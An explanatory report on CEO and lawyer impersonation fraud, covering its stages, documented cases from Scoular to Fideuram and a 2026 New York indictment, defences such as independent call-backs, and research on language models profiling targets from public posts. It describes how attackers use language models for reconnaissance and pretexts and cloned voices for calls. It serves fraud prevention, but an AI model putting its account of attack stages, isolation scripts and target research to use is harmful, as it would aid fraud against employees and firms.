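# Fraud that combines AI research on a target with cloned voices: how it works and how to stop it

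## How impersonation fraud works and what AI adds

Impersonation fraud is the crime of posing as someone the victim trusts to obtain money, information or access to a computer system. In a typical corporate case, an employee who can release payments receives an email that appears to come from the chief executive. The email describes a confidential deal, asks for a transfer within hours or days, and tells the employee not to discuss it with anyone. The employee then sends the money to an account the fraudster controls. The fraudster does not need to break into anything, because the employee is authorized to make the transfer.

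Investigators call this business email compromise (BEC), a fraud in which someone uses a false or hijacked business identity to ask an employee for a payment or data. The version with the chief executive is also called "CEO fraud". The FBI's 2016 public notice *Business E-mail Compromise* lists it with four others: a supplier's invoice with new bank details, payment requests sent to vendors from an employee's hacked account, a supposed lawyer with an urgent confidential matter, and a request for staff tax records.

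Victims filed 24,768 business email compromise (BEC) complaints with the FBI's Internet Crime Complaint Center in 2025 and lost $3.05 billion, more than in any other category except investment fraud, according to the FBI's *2025 IC3 Annual Report* (2026). An earlier FBI notice, *Business Email Compromise* (2024), put worldwide exposed losses, which include both attempted and completed transfers, at $55.5 billion between October 2013 and December 2023.

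Scoular, an American commodities trader, lost $17.2 million this way in 2014, with no AI involved. Emails in the chief executive's name told the company's controller that Scoular was buying a Chinese company under the supervision of the US Securities and Exchange Commission, and asked him to "please only communicate with me through this email". He wired $780,000, then $7 million the next day and $9.4 million three days after that, according to Nextgov's *Commodities Trading Firm Wires $17.2 Million to Phishing Scammer* (2015). Scoular really had been discussing expansion in China, but Infosecurity Magazine's *Email Scam Netted $17m From Single Firm* reports that nobody knows whether the fraudsters had found this out or were lucky.

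The emails directed Scoular's controller to get the bank details from an accountant at KPMG, the company's real accounting firm. CIO's *Omaha's Scoular Co. loses $17 million after spearphishing attack* reported that the accountant existed but had never heard of Scoular. The email address and phone number given for him belonged to the fraudsters, and when the controller called the number, someone answered posing as the accountant.

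### Six stages, by hand and with AI

The Scoular fraud had six stages: gathering facts about the target, writing the pretext, impersonating someone, cutting the employee off from colleagues, obtaining the payment or access, and moving the proceeds. A compound impersonation attack is one in which facts gathered at the start make a later impersonation believable. Two kinds of AI are relevant to these attacks: language models, which write text and increasingly carry out whole tasks from written instructions, and voice-cloning tools, which produce speech that sounds like a particular person.

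Reconnaissance means learning about an organisation and its people before approaching them. Much of the material is open-source intelligence (OSINT), which is information from public sources such as company pages, filings and social media. BEC gangs did this work patiently long before language models. The FBI noted in 2016 that they could identify the people and procedures behind a company's wire transfers, that some sent preliminary emails asking for names or travel dates, and that requests had coincided with the executive's business trips. The sums resembled the company's ordinary payments. *Beyond Data Privacy* (2025), a survey of privacy risks from language models, reports that a model now does the same collecting and sorting in far less time and at far lower cost. Research that was once worth doing only against a company of Scoular's size is therefore probably now worth doing against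 a firm with thirty employees. Defenders may see the preliminary emails but almost nothing else of this stage, because someone reading a public page leaves them no useful trace.

The pretext is the invented story that explains why the target should do what the fraudster asks. Many older pretexts were poor, even in frauds that succeeded. In 2018 the SEC published an investigation of nine listed companies that had together lost nearly $100 million to BEC. According to the Journal of Accountancy's *After investigation, SEC issues cyberfraud alert* (2018), the emails from fake executives gave few details and often contained spelling and grammar mistakes. They described foreign deals that were unusual for most of the companies, and usually went to mid-level staff who rarely dealt with the executive being impersonated.

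A language model removes the mistakes and fits the story to the company. *Beyond Data Privacy* cites studies in which a model drafted a convincing targeted email in five minutes, compared with several hours for a human team. Bad grammar was never a dependable warning sign (the FBI was already describing the requests as well worded in 2016), and it is now close to useless. But AI's contribution should not be overstated, because clumsy stories were enough to take millions from listed companies in the SEC's cases. AI probably helps by letting one person write more stories and by making them good enough to fool careful employees who would have caught the clumsy ones.

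Email impersonation needs a lookalike address or a hijacked account. Phone impersonation used to need a person to play the part, which limited the fraud. An accomplice could pose as an accountant or lawyer whom the employee had never met, but few could imitate a boss whose voice the employee heard every week. In the SEC's cases, the fraudsters used the names of real law firms and lawyers but gave contact details that led to a co-conspirator, according to *SEC Issues Report of Investigation on Cyber-Related Frauds Perpetrated Against Public Companies*, by the lawyers Downes, Evangelakos and colleagues.

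A voice clone, synthetic speech made to sound like a particular real person, lifts that limit. As *The Age of Sensorial Zero Trust* (2025) describes it, one neural network, the encoder, reduces a short recording to a compact description of the speaker's tone, accent and cadence, and a second, the decoder, applies that description to new words. The recording can be under thirty seconds long, according to *AI-Driven Cybersecurity Threats* (2026), a survey of attacks and defences, and listeners are poor at telling the clone from the real speaker. Voice phishing, or vishing, means deceiving someone by telephone or voice message into paying or giving up access. Verizon's *2026 DBIR Executive Summary* (2026), based on the company's yearly study of data breaches, reports that attackers are increasingly using voice and other mobile techniques. Cloning a voice does not hide where a call comes from,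 so the calling number and the sending domain can still be checked.

Fraudsters try to cut the employee off from colleagues, because one conversation in a corridor can undo all the earlier work. They have traditionally done this through instructions and timing. Scoular's controller was told that a regulator's rules required him to keep quiet. The FBI described supposed lawyers who pressed for quick or secret handling at the end of the working day or week, when international financial institutions were about to close. AI makes it easier to keep up contact with the employee for as long as the fraud takes. *Small models, big threats* (2026) simulated a language model that ran the whole correspondence with targeted employees, assuming the attacker already had access to the company's email accounts. It also simulated telephone fraud in which a model composed replies during the call and a speech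 generator voiced them in real time. The paper estimates the computing power such frauds need, but not how many people would pay. The estimates matter because a small model can run on a fraudster's own machine, and if it is an open-weight model, one whose parameters anyone can download, its developer can't see how it is used.

The victim then makes a payment or, in the other variant, gives the attacker access by handing over a password or login code or resetting somebody's account. ASIS International's *Average Cost Of A Data Breach Hits Six Million Dollars* reports on an IBM study of 602 organisations that suffered data breaches between March 2025 and February 2026. Attackers used voice and text-message phishing in 17 per cent of the attacks. They used social engineering, the manipulation of people to get round security, for example by posing as help-desk staff, in 13 per cent. AI changes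 the payment or the granting of access very little. However good the voice, an employee still has to enter a payment to an unfamiliar account or approve a reset, and the organisation's own systems record it.

The oldest defence, the call-back, also applies here. The person who receives the request ends the contact and rings the supposed requester on a number already held on file. The FBI recommended this in 2016 and specified using previously known numbers, never those in the request. Scoular's controller did phone, but the fraudsters had supplied the number, so the call only reassured him. He needed an independent check, one that the attacker cannot answer because it uses a channel or a person the attacker did not supply. Dual approval, which requires two authorised people to each release a payment, helps for the same reason, provided the second person does some checking of their own.

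Fraudsters don't need AI to move the proceeds. In 2016 the FBI described money mules, often victims of romance or employment scams, who received the funds and sent them abroad. Downes and colleagues add that the money also disperses quickly through shell corporations and accounts under false identities. By 2024 the FBI was reporting more transfers to accounts held by payment processors and cryptocurrency exchanges, with banks in Britain and Hong Kong as common intermediate stops. Every transfer records the receiving account, but the SEC's nine companies had those account details and still recovered almost nothing.

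### Why the stages are worth more together

Most of these steps have an obvious weakness on their own. An email from a slightly wrong address gives the recipient a reason to check it. A call from a chief executive who has never phoned before is strange, and a request to transfer money to an unknown company is odd even in a familiar voice.

When these techniques are combined, each step makes flaws in another harder to notice. The email explains in advance why the chief executive will call. The caller then uses the correct project name, which an outsider supposedly could not know, so the employee stops listening for flaws in the voice. Hearing the voice in turn removes any doubt about the email address. *AI-Driven Cybersecurity Threats* lists a 2020 case in which a cloned director's voice and forged emails persuaded a bank manager to authorise 17 transfers, for a loss of $35 million.

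The employee's mistake is to count one source twice. Suppose, using invented figures, that the employee thinks one fake email in ten would look this convincing and one fake call in ten would sound this convincing. If the two were independent, a fraud would pass both one time in a hundred (1/10 × 1/10). But the same fraudster prepared both from the same research, and anyone who can produce the email can usually produce the call. If the call succeeds nine times in ten once the email has, a fraud passes both nine times in a hundred (1/10 × 9/10), which is nine times the employee's estimate. A call-back to a number on file is much stronger evidence than a second message because its result does not depend on the fraudster's preparation.

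Combining the stages of such a fraud used to take a group of people. Scoular's attackers apparently set up email addresses in Germany, France and Israel, used servers in Moscow, and had someone ready to answer a telephone. INTERPOL (2026) now warns of "agentic AI", systems that carry out multi-step tasks by themselves, planning and running entire fraud campaigns. INTERPOL estimates that AI-enhanced fraud is 4.5 times as profitable as traditional methods, but this figure covers financial fraud in general and may not hold for business email compromise.

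Complaints to the police mention AI much less often than these warnings would suggest. Only 135 of the BEC complaints that the FBI received in 2025 referred to AI, with losses of $30.3 million. That is about 0.5% of the complaints and 1% of the losses. The count is almost certainly too low, because a victim who paid after reading a well-written email cannot tell whether AI wrote it, and the FBI suspects that many victims of investment fraud do not realise how far AI was involved. The average loss in the 135 complaints was about $224,000, against $123,000 for BEC as a whole, though a few large cases could account for the difference.

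### The Synthetic Trust Attack Model

Other papers divide the sequence differently. Ashraf's *Synthetic Trust Attacks* (2026) proposes an eight-stage Synthetic Trust Attack Model. *A Multi-Turn Framework for Evaluating AI Misuse in Fraud and Cybercrime Scenarios* (2026) uses six stages, one of which, scaling, has no counterpart in the older fraud. The lists correspond roughly as follows.

| Stage | Ashraf | *A Multi-Turn Framework* |
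|---|---|---|
| Gather facts | Reconnaissance | Intelligence gathering and reconnaissance |
| Write the pretext | Persona reconstruction | Planning; falsification |
| Impersonate | Identity synthesis; channel orchestration | Falsification |
| Cut the employee off | Trigger activation; decision compression | Engagement and execution |
| Obtain payment or access | Compliance extraction | Engagement and execution |
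| Move the proceeds | Post-attack leverage | No direct counterpart |

Ashraf runs an AI and marketing agency and chairs the Pakistan chapter of AAAI, an association of AI researchers. His main contribution is the idea of decision compression, in which attackers deliberately limit the time and channels a victim has to confirm an identity before acting. They do this with deadlines, rank and secrecy, and by keeping the victim busy on every line of communication that could be used to check. His example is the Hong Kong fraud of January 2024, in which a finance employee paid out about HK$200 million after a video call with fake colleagues. Ashraf argues that breaking off the call to verify the participants would have looked unprofessional. He concludes that companies spend too much on detecting fake media and too little on protecting the moment of decision. He recommends pausing for at least five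 minutes before any large payment, checking through a stored contact, and requiring approval from two people.

The model is one practitioner's framework, and the Hong Kong fraud is the only case he has coded with it. Even in that case, the central variable is unclear, because he codes the time window as "compressed" with "same-day" in brackets, though his codebook defines the first as 5 to 30 minutes and the second as 30 minutes to 24 hours. He acknowledges that no controlled experiment has tested the model, that spectacular losses are overrepresented in public reports, and that nobody has checked whether two people coding the same case would agree.

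Older cases also don't fit well with the emphasis on speed. Scoular's three transfers took four days. One of the SEC's nine companies made 14 payments to a fake executive over several weeks, according to the law firm Perkins Coie, until a foreign bank raised the alarm. Even the compliance figures that Ashraf cites, 46 per cent for an AI scam agent against 18 per cent for human operators, come from conversations that lasted a week. Employees at both companies may still have rushed each payment, but they had days to ask somebody. The loss of channels is the part of Ashraf's idea that fits best, since the victims went on talking only to the fraudsters.

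Ashraf proposes four hypotheses but has tested none of them. He expects frauds that switch channels at least twice to give victims less time to decide, and AI-assisted frauds that run over several days to win more compliance than single contacts. He also expects attackers to forge the origin records that some publishers now attach to images and recordings, as those records become common. Finally, he predicts that as more companies adopt call-backs, more attackers will arrange to answer them with a cloned voice. The fraudsters who targeted Scoular in 2014 did this with a human voice. Calling a number already on file would have defeated them, but it would not stop an attacker who had diverted the executive's own line.

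## What the documented cases show

Police, prosecutors and journalists have described frauds that used a cloned voice or face, but their reports vary in quality. A headline that mentions AI may be based on a court filing or only on a victim's memory of a phone call, and two reports of the same fraud can disagree about who called whom. Anyone comparing these cases first has to examine each one separately.

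### How to read a reported case

A useful account of a case gives the order of contact, including which channel the attacker used first, what followed, and whose identity the attacker borrowed each time. It lists the facts the attacker must have known and where an outsider could have found them. A chief executive's name is on the company website, but a finance manager's mobile number usually isn't. It also describes any check the victim made, including who supplied the phone number used for the check or the person who answered. It gives separate figures for the money sent, stopped and recovered, because news reports often combine these figures.

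The evidence that AI was involved needs its own grade. In the cases below, the strongest basis for saying AI was used is a criminal charge. An American grand jury has to find probable cause before it returns an indictment, and prosecutors know they will have to prove the allegation in court. They can still be wrong, and an indictment gives only their side. A police assessment is a little weaker. Detectives have usually interviewed the victim and read the messages, but they often brief reporters before they know how the attackers worked. When a report relies on unnamed sources, readers can't judge how the sources know what they claim. The victim's guess is the weakest evidence, since someone who recognised a voice can't tell whether software or a good mimic produced it.

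A recording of the call, or cloning software on a seized computer, would be better evidence than any of these. But few victims record their calls, and investigators seldom publish what they find on a suspect's computer.

One of the first cases to make headlines shows how thin the evidence for a cloned voice can be. In 2019 the head of a British energy company sent about €220,000 to an account in Hungary after a call from someone he took to be his boss at the German parent company. The company's insurer, Euler Hermes, said that software had produced the voice, largely because the victim had recognised his boss's slight German accent and the melody of his speech. The fraudsters later rang again for a second payment. He refused because a refund they had promised had not arrived and the call came from an Austrian number, neither of which showed how the voice was made.

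### Fideuram, February 2026

In February 2026 Paolo Molesini received a WhatsApp message that appeared to come from Carlo Messina, chief executive of Intesa Sanpaolo, Italy's biggest lender. Molesini was then chairman of Fideuram, Intesa's private banking arm. The message asked for urgent help with an overseas transaction. Someone who seemed to be a senior partner at a prominent law firm then phoned and confirmed the instruction. Molesini told his finance department to arrange a series of transfers, mainly to accounts in China and Hong Kong, and €95 million (about $108 million) left the bank. This account comes from Reuters' *AI messaging scam costs Italy's top bank Intesa millions, sources say* (2026), which relied on two unnamed people and credited the newspaper Corriere della Sera with the first report.

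The attackers may not have needed any inside information. Messina's and Molesini's jobs are public, and large law firms list their partners online. A partner who speaks at conferences has probably left recordings good enough to clone his voice. Molesini's mobile number and the name of a lawyer he would expect to hear from on such a deal would have been harder to find, and how the attackers got them is not public.

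The attackers themselves placed the lawyer's call that appeared to confirm the request. Nobody seems to have made an independent check before the money left. Calling the chairman back on the number on file would not have exposed the fraud, because he had given the instruction himself and would have confirmed it to the finance staff or a second approver. A call to Messina himself, or to the real lawyer through the firm's switchboard, could have exposed it. A company that calls back only the last person to pass on a request, and not the person who supposedly started it, will miss a fraud in which the attackers have already deceived a senior executive.

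Fideuram quickly noticed irregularities in the transfers and alerted banks and authorities in several countries. They recovered roughly €53 million. The rest passed through a network of overseas accounts and into cryptocurrency, and Reuters' sources put the missing sum at about €36 million. Together these figures make €89 million, which is €6 million short of the total. Rounding to the nearest million could explain about €1.5 million of that at most. The difference may be money that banks have frozen but not yet returned, or the sources may have given figures from different dates. Until the gap is explained, the loss is best put at between €36 million and €42 million.

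The sources tie AI only to the lawyer's voice, not to the WhatsApp message, although the headline calls the case an "AI messaging scam". Intesa and Fideuram declined to comment. Milan prosecutors are investigating a foreign national who lives outside Europe on suspicion of computer fraud, which does not require a voice clone. If Molesini had never spoken to the lawyer before, an accomplice who sounded confident on the phone would have worked as well as a cloned voice, as the false KPMG accountant did at Scoular.

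The public heard nothing of this for seven months. Molesini resigned in March, citing personal reasons, and the bank gave no further explanation at the time. Neither he nor any other Fideuram executive is under investigation. If a bank of this size can lose €95 million without a public statement, smaller firms have probably kept quiet about many smaller losses, and the published cases are a poor guide to how common these frauds are.

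### The New York indictment

On 5 November 2026, federal prosecutors in Manhattan unsealed an indictment that describes much the same method on a larger scale. The charges against Jacob Soall, Sharon Hazan and Guy Sheetrit include money laundering, wire fraud and identity theft. According to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Three Foreign Nationals Arrested And Charged With Scheme To Use Super Intelligence* (2026), police in Spain arrested Soall in June and Hazan in August, police in Britain arrested Sheetrit in September, and extradition requests for all three are pending.

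No jury has considered these allegations. Sheetrit's lawyers deny the charges, according to *A fake CEO, then a fake lawyer* (Heaton, 2026). Lawyers for Soall and Sheetrit did not immediately reply to the Associated Press, which could not establish whether Hazan had a lawyer (*3 charged in scheme to use AI to impersonate CEOs and attorneys*, ABC News, 2026).

Prosecutors allege that the group targeted thousands of companies and usually approached people in accounting. The group emailed an employee in the chief executive's name to ask for help with a confidential transaction. It then tried to get the employee on a phone or video call, where it used AI to mimic the chief executive's voice and sometimes face. The impersonator told the employee to contact a lawyer at a large firm who was supposedly working on the deal. Another member played the lawyer and eventually gave the employee the account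 details for the transfer.

Some of the opening messages came through electronic signature services such as DocuSign. These messages normally arrive from the service's real address, so an employee who has learned to look for a misspelt domain will not discover that the chief executive did not send them.

According to the indictment quoted in *Deepfakes Don't Wire Money* (Brinsa, 2026), the group also generally used the identities of real lawyers, often from the fifty largest firms in the world. An employee who searched for the name would have found a real lawyer with a practice and might have counted this as a check, although it confirms only that the lawyer exists. As at Scoular, the employee contacted the impostor on the fake boss's instructions, whereas at Fideuram the fake lawyer called Molesini. The New York method may be more persuasive, because calling someone probably feels more like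 checking than receiving a call does.

Soall, who allegedly posed mainly as British lawyers, kept a handwritten script titled "Lawyer Call". The passages Brinsa quotes tell the employee that the deal has to stay secret because the company for sale is publicly listed, and they mention insider trading. If the employee asks whether any colleague has signed the same confidentiality agreement, the lawyer is to reply that nobody has yet and that the chief executive predicted the question. An employee who heard this would feel that checking with a colleague meant disobeying the boss. Bot Mutiny's *Three Men Charged With Using AI to Impersonate CEOs and Lawyers* (2026), which summarises the Justice Department's release, also reports that the script was meant to stop employees discussing the calls with colleagues.

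A caller's demand for secrecy about an acquisition is hard to dismiss, because real lawyers ask for secrecy before a deal and insider trading law restricts who may know about it. But a real confidentiality agreement almost never forbids an employee to call the company's own chief executive or legal department, so an instruction not to call them is a warning sign, however convincing the voice is.

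The group would not have needed to know much about each company, because the story of a secret acquisition fits almost any firm large enough to buy another. Besides the story, the attackers needed the chief executive's name, a sample of the executive's voice, and the name and contact details of someone in accounting who could release a large wire transfer. Unlike the Scoular fraud, the New York scheme seems to have worked without matching the company's real plans, which would help explain how one group could approach thousands of companies.

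#### The money and the missing victims

Prosecutors put total losses at more than $129 million between July 2024 and February 2026. ABC News' *Trio used AI to impersonate corporate execs* (2026) lists the six losses they itemised: $11,578,474 from a British financial technology company, $5,242,747 from a pet food company in Florida, $4,829,580 from a hospital system in Missouri, $4,639,918 from a mutual fund company in Massachusetts, $2,968,497 from a hospital system in California and $2,684,580 from a bank in Rhode Island. These add up to about $31.9 million. The announcement gives no victims or individual sums for the other $97 million, about three quarters of the total.

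The six cases are also probably not typical, since prosecutors tend to announce large, well-documented losses. The smallest loss is more than twenty times the average of about $123,000 in the business email compromise complaints that the FBI received in 2025. The cases do show a range of targets, since only three of the six are financial companies.

This case makes the $30.3 million that the FBI counted for AI-related business email compromise in 2025 look even more incomplete. If the group had stolen its $129 million at a steady rate, it would have taken about $77 million that year. Some of the victims are foreign companies that may never have complained to the FBI, and others may have complained without mentioning AI.

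Figures in the press coverage are worth checking against the original announcement. The release describes a scheme to steal "more than $100 million" in its opening and gives $129 million further down, so both figures are in circulation. Greig (2026) reports in *CEO-spoofing scammers indicted for using AI* that Hazan boasted of laundering $400 million since 1994. According to Bot Mutiny's summary of the release, he claimed to have been a launderer since 1994 and to have laundered more than $400 million in the past three years. Nobody has shown either version of his boast to be true.

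#### How firmly prosecutors establish the use of AI

This case has the best evidence of AI use among those described here, because prosecutors allege it in a charging document. The Justice Department's release uses the term "super intelligence", which usually means AI that far exceeds human ability. Some headlines took the term at face value, including *3 Men Charged in Alleged $129M Scheme to Impersonate CEOs With Superintelligence* (McClallen, 2026). Brinsa points out that the indictment refers only to artificial intelligence. It describes the use of AI to imitate voices and faces.

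The allegation of imitation is firmer for the chief executives than for the lawyers. According to the release's summary, the group imitated the voices or images of both, but its step-by-step account mentions the technology only for the calls from the supposed chief executive. A man reading the lawyer's part from a handwritten script may have used his own voice, or software that changed it. An employee who had never met the lawyer would have had no voice to compare it with, so the group had little reason to imitate the real one.

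Prosecutors have not named the tools, so nobody outside the investigation can tell whether a commercial voice-cloning company could have identified the group as a suspicious customer, or whether the group ran an open-weight model on its own machines.

In both the Fideuram and New York cases, the fraudsters impersonated an executive first and then a lawyer, and moved the money towards China and then into cryptocurrency. This doesn't show that the same people were behind them, because the pattern is at least as old as the Scoular fraud and common enough for separate gangs to have copied it. Heaton thinks the second voice is there to stop anyone checking, which is probably right, but it also supplies the bank details.

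### Arup and Moratti

The best-known case, the Hong Kong fraud that Ashraf analysed, dates from January 2024. A finance employee in the Hong Kong office of Arup, a British engineering company, received a message about a secret transaction, supposedly from the group's chief financial officer in Britain. The employee suspected phishing, but was then invited to a video conference and saw and heard what appeared to be the chief financial officer and several colleagues. The employee then made 15 transfers totalling about HK$200 million (some $25 million) to five Hong Kong bank accounts, and discovered the fraud only after asking head office. Hong Kong police described the case in February 2024 without naming the company. The Financial Times identified it as Arup that May, and Arup confirmed that the fraudsters had used fake voices and images.

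The case is useful because the employee was suspicious at the right moment. The video call served as a check, but it removed the suspicion because the attackers had arranged the meeting and supplied the other participants. The employee did not check with anyone independent of the attackers until contacting head office, after the last transfer.

The evidence that the attackers used AI is a police assessment that the company later supported. Police believed that the attackers had made the video beforehand from footage available online, and told reporters that the false colleagues gave instructions without really conversing. If that is right, one unexpected question might have exposed them in 2024. Such a question would be less effective against newer software that converts the attacker's speech into someone else's voice during the conversation, unless the attacker could not know the answer.

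Reuters reports that in 2025 fraudsters used AI to mimic an Italian minister's voice and persuaded Massimo Moratti, the oil businessman who once owned the football club Inter Milan, to send nearly €1 million to an overseas account. The minister was Guido Crosetto, the defence minister. Callers who claimed to be from his ministry said that the government needed money quickly to free journalists held hostage in the Middle East, and that the Bank of Italy would repay it. They approached several other wealthy Italians with the same story. The fraud began to come to light when businessmen who knew Crosetto contacted him directly, a simple independent check. The authorities later recovered Moratti's money.

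Reuters mentions AI in the Crosetto case in a single sentence and gives no source, so the claim deserves a low grade. The pretext is older than voice cloning. In 2015 and 2016 a gang posed as the French defence minister, Jean-Yves Le Drian, and asked rich people for ransom money to free French hostages. During video calls one of them wore a silicone mask of Le Drian's face. The gang took more than €50 million, and in 2020 a Paris court convicted Gilbert Chikli. NBC Bay Area had earlier described him as widely credited with pioneering the fake chief executive fraud. Crosetto's impersonators used almost the same story, and probably needed fewer people and no mask.

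### Attempts that failed

On 8 October 2024, an employee at a large New York investment firm, one of the targets in the New York indictment, received an email in the chief executive's name. It came through an electronic signature service, with a confidentiality agreement attached and the name of an outside lawyer to call. The employee was deceived and authorised a transfer of $2.85 million, but the firm's operations department stopped it at the last moment, according to *Fake CEOs, stolen millions* (Edelson, 2026).

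Prosecutors do not explain in the indictment why the department stepped in. The department may have had a rule about new payees, or somebody may have thought the payment odd. The firm had an advantage because people who had not been on the calls could still hold the money. About a month later, prosecutors say, the Rhode Island bank lost $2.68 million to the same routine. Brinsa notes that the fraud deceived its target in both cases, but that other staff stopped it in New York. The public documents don't describe the Rhode Island bank's controls, so they don't show whether it had a similar department.

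In July 2024 an executive at Ferrari received WhatsApp messages from an unfamiliar number. The sender claimed to be the chief executive, Benedetto Vigna, mentioned a large confidential acquisition, and asked the executive to be ready to sign a confidentiality agreement. A phone call followed, in a good imitation of Vigna's southern Italian accent. The executive noticed slightly mechanical intonation and asked for the title of a book that Vigna had recommended to him a few days earlier, and the caller hung up.

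The flaw in the voice made the executive suspicious, and the question confirmed the suspicion. The answer was recent and came from a private conversation, so research on public sources would not have found it. An attacker who had been reading Vigna's messages might have known it. That makes such a question weaker than calling back on a stored number, but it is quicker, and the executive could ask it without ending the call. Bloomberg reported the incident from unnamed sources, so the evidence that the voice was cloned consists of their account and what the executive heard.

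The password manager company LastPass described another failed attempt in April 2024. An employee received WhatsApp calls, texts and at least one voicemail in the voice of the chief executive, Karim Toubba. The employee ignored them and told the security team, because the company did not do business on WhatsApp and the messages were oddly urgent. Since the employee never accepted the channel, no call-back was needed. LastPass did not say what the caller would have asked for, so this may not have been a payment fraud. The company judged the audio to be a deepfake, and had a voicemail on which to base that judgment.

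Software that detects fake audio had no reported role in any of these attempts. The defences that worked were a department that could hold a payment, a question about a private conversation, and an employee who refused to take instructions on an unofficial channel. But companies choose which cases to publicise, and one that used detection software successfully might not want attackers to know.

### Whether a language model did the research or the writing

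Public records rarely show whether attackers used a language model for their research or writing. In the cases above, every specific claim about AI concerns a voice or a face. Nobody has publicly explained how Fideuram's attackers chose Molesini or who wrote the message to him. In the New York case, the part of the opening email that prosecutors have quoted is short and plain enough that anyone could have written it.

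Detailed research on a target does not prove that the fraudsters used AI, either. In a 2016 fake chief executive case, Israeli prosecutors said the suspects had collected the names of European companies' employees and details of what the companies owed their vendors. They then sent forged documents to the people in charge of finance, posing as chief executives or as vendors who were owed money. NBC Bay Area lists Electrolux, Bosch, Chanel, Kia and Toyota among the companies in the case, and says some of the targets did not fall for it. If the same fraud happened today, reporters would very likely credit a language model for the detail.

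The gap exists because a cloned voice reaches the victim, who can tell the police about it, while a language model's work stays on the attacker's computer or in an AI provider's records. Investigators have to obtain one of these to see it. The handwritten New York script is the closest thing in these cases to evidence of who chose the words, but the person who wrote it out could have copied it from a screen.

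So the published cases are fairly good evidence about impersonation and payment, and poor evidence about preparation. The table sets them side by side.

| Case | Contact, in order | Money | Check or interruption | Basis for saying AI was used |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| British energy firm, 2019 | Phone calls as the parent company's boss | About €220,000 sent | Victim refused a second payment after a refund failed to arrive and an Austrian number rang | Insurer, relying largely on the victim's impression |
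| Arup, 2024 | Message as the finance chief, then a group video call | About HK$200 million sent | Video call supplied by the attackers; employee asked head office too late | Police assessment, which Arup supported |
| LastPass, 2024 | WhatsApp calls, texts and voicemail as the chief executive | None | Employee rejected the channel and reported it | Company's own judgement |
| Ferrari, 2024 | WhatsApp messages, then a call, as the chief executive | None | Question about a private conversation | Unnamed sources |
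| New York investment firm, October 2024 | Email as the chief executive, then an outside lawyer | $2.85 million authorised, none lost | Operations department stopped the transfer; reason not public | Charged, not proved |
| Other companies in the New York indictment, 2024–2026 | Email and call as the chief executive, then an outside lawyer | More than $129 million taken, of which six losses make up $31.9 million | Not public | Charged, not proved |
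| Moratti, 2025 | Calls as ministry staff and as the defence minister | Nearly €1 million sent, later recovered | Other businessmen contacted the minister directly | Press report with no stated source |
| Fideuram, 2026 | WhatsApp message as Intesa's chief executive, then a call as a lawyer | €95 million sent, about €53 million recovered | Lawyer's call supplied by the attackers; bank noticed irregularities after the transfers | Unnamed sources, for the lawyer's voice only |

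## Checking what outsiders can learn about an organisation

The attackers in the New York and Fideuram cases relied on a few facts about their targets, such as who worked in accounting or which lawyer the chairman would believe. An organisation can do an exposure audit, which means looking itself up to see how many such facts a stranger could collect. It has to do this before an attack, since it will rarely notice attackers researching it.

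### The facts that make an impersonation work

Fraudsters need to know who can approve a payment and which executive that person reports to, so that they can impersonate someone the person will obey. They can use current deals and the names of outside advisers to invent a reason for the payment. Travel plans show when the real executive will be hard to reach, and samples of the executive's writing and speech help make the message and the cloned voice convincing.

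An attacker may read a fact about an organisation on a public page, infer it from several pages, or find it in a hacked mailbox.

| Fact | Published | Inferred | In a breached mailbox |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who may approve payments | Job adverts and profiles that describe payment duties | Likely approvers, from job titles | Actual approvers and their limits |
| Who reports to whom | Management pages, annual reports | A rough chart, from job titles | The actual chain, including deputies |
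| Deals and advisers | Announcements, law firms' publicity | Possible deals, from hiring and event posts | Drafts, invoices, payments due |
| Travel | Conference programmes, out-of-office replies | Regular trips, from past years | Calendars and bookings |
| Writing style | Posts, articles, shareholder letters | Likely tone in private messages | How the person writes to each colleague |
| Recorded speech | Results calls, interviews, podcasts | Nothing | Voicemails saved as attachments |

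Inferred facts are sometimes wrong, which can give the attacker away, but facts from a mailbox are usually right and up to date. Intruders search a mailbox for evidence of financial transactions, according to *Cyber Criminals Conduct Business Email Compromise through Exploitation of Cloud-Based Email Services*, a 2020 notice from IC3, the FBI's complaint centre. They often add rules that delete key messages, and may forward mail to an outside account. They then pose as a supplier or customer and ask for pending payments to be sent to a new bank account. They also use the address book to find new targets.

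An exposure audit cannot detect what a fraudster learns from a compromised mailbox, and that mailbox may belong to a supplier whose systems the organisation can't see. To protect the organisation's own mailboxes, IC3 recommends that administrators prohibit automatic forwarding to outside addresses, set alerts for foreign logins and keep records of mailbox changes for at least 90 days.

The timing of a fraudulent request can matter as much as its content. In property sales, fraudsters followed the progress of a sale and asked for a change of account or payment method at the right moment, according to IC3's *Business E-mail Compromise E-mail Account Compromise The 5 Billion Dollar Scam* (2017). Complaints from title companies, which handle the transfer of ownership in American property sales, rose 480 per cent in 2016.

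### What a language model can infer from public profiles

Language models have made inference much cheaper. *Context-Aware Spear Phishing* (2026) describes an attacker with no inside access who uses a model to draw a person's interests, relationships, emotions and recent events out of public posts, images and metadata. Casoria and Romano (2026), in *Social-HUMINT*, measured how accurate such profiles are. (HUMINT is short for human intelligence, meaning information obtained from people.)

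The researchers recruited 14 cybersecurity professionals from their own network, all with active public profiles on Facebook and LinkedIn. With the participants' written consent, the researchers' software collected what any logged-in user of the two sites could see. Language models sorted this material into fields such as jobs, degrees and places visited. Each participant then marked the items in their compiled profile as correct or incorrect and noted what was missing.

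The profiles contained 711 correct items and 15 wrong ones, and left out 25. Precision, the share of listed items that were right, was 711/726, or 97.9 per cent. Recall, the share of relevant items that were listed, was 711/736, or 96.6 per cent. The F1 score combines the two as 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall), which gives 97.3 per cent. It falls sharply if either measure is low, so a program can't score well by listing everything it finds. A conventional name-recognition program, run on the same pages, found 536 of the 736 items but added 4,930 wrong ones, for an F1 of 17.3 per cent, so the language models' biggest advantage was in discarding irrelevant items.

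The recall figure is probably a little too high, because participants who have forgotten an old post will not notice that the profile lacks it, and the omission goes uncounted. Casoria and Romano instead call the figure a lower bound, because participants may not remember everything they have made public. One participant, who had the richest profile, accounted for 20 of the 25 known omissions.

The models also inferred things the participants had not stated, including their tone, privacy awareness and level of access inside their organisations. Participants rated 12 such attributes and six suggested conversation topics from 0 to 5, and the average was 4.73. Organisational access, the attribute most useful to a fraudster, was rated 4.57.

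These ratings are weaker evidence than the F1 score because people readily accept descriptions of themselves. In a 1949 study by the psychologist Bertram Forer, students gave an average rating of about 4.3 out of 5 to a personality sketch that each thought was written for them, though all had received the same text. This is less of a worry for concrete claims, such as someone's main language, than for vague ones about tone. The study that produced the 4.73 did not also ask participants to rate a stranger's profile, which would have shown how much of that score came from this tendency.

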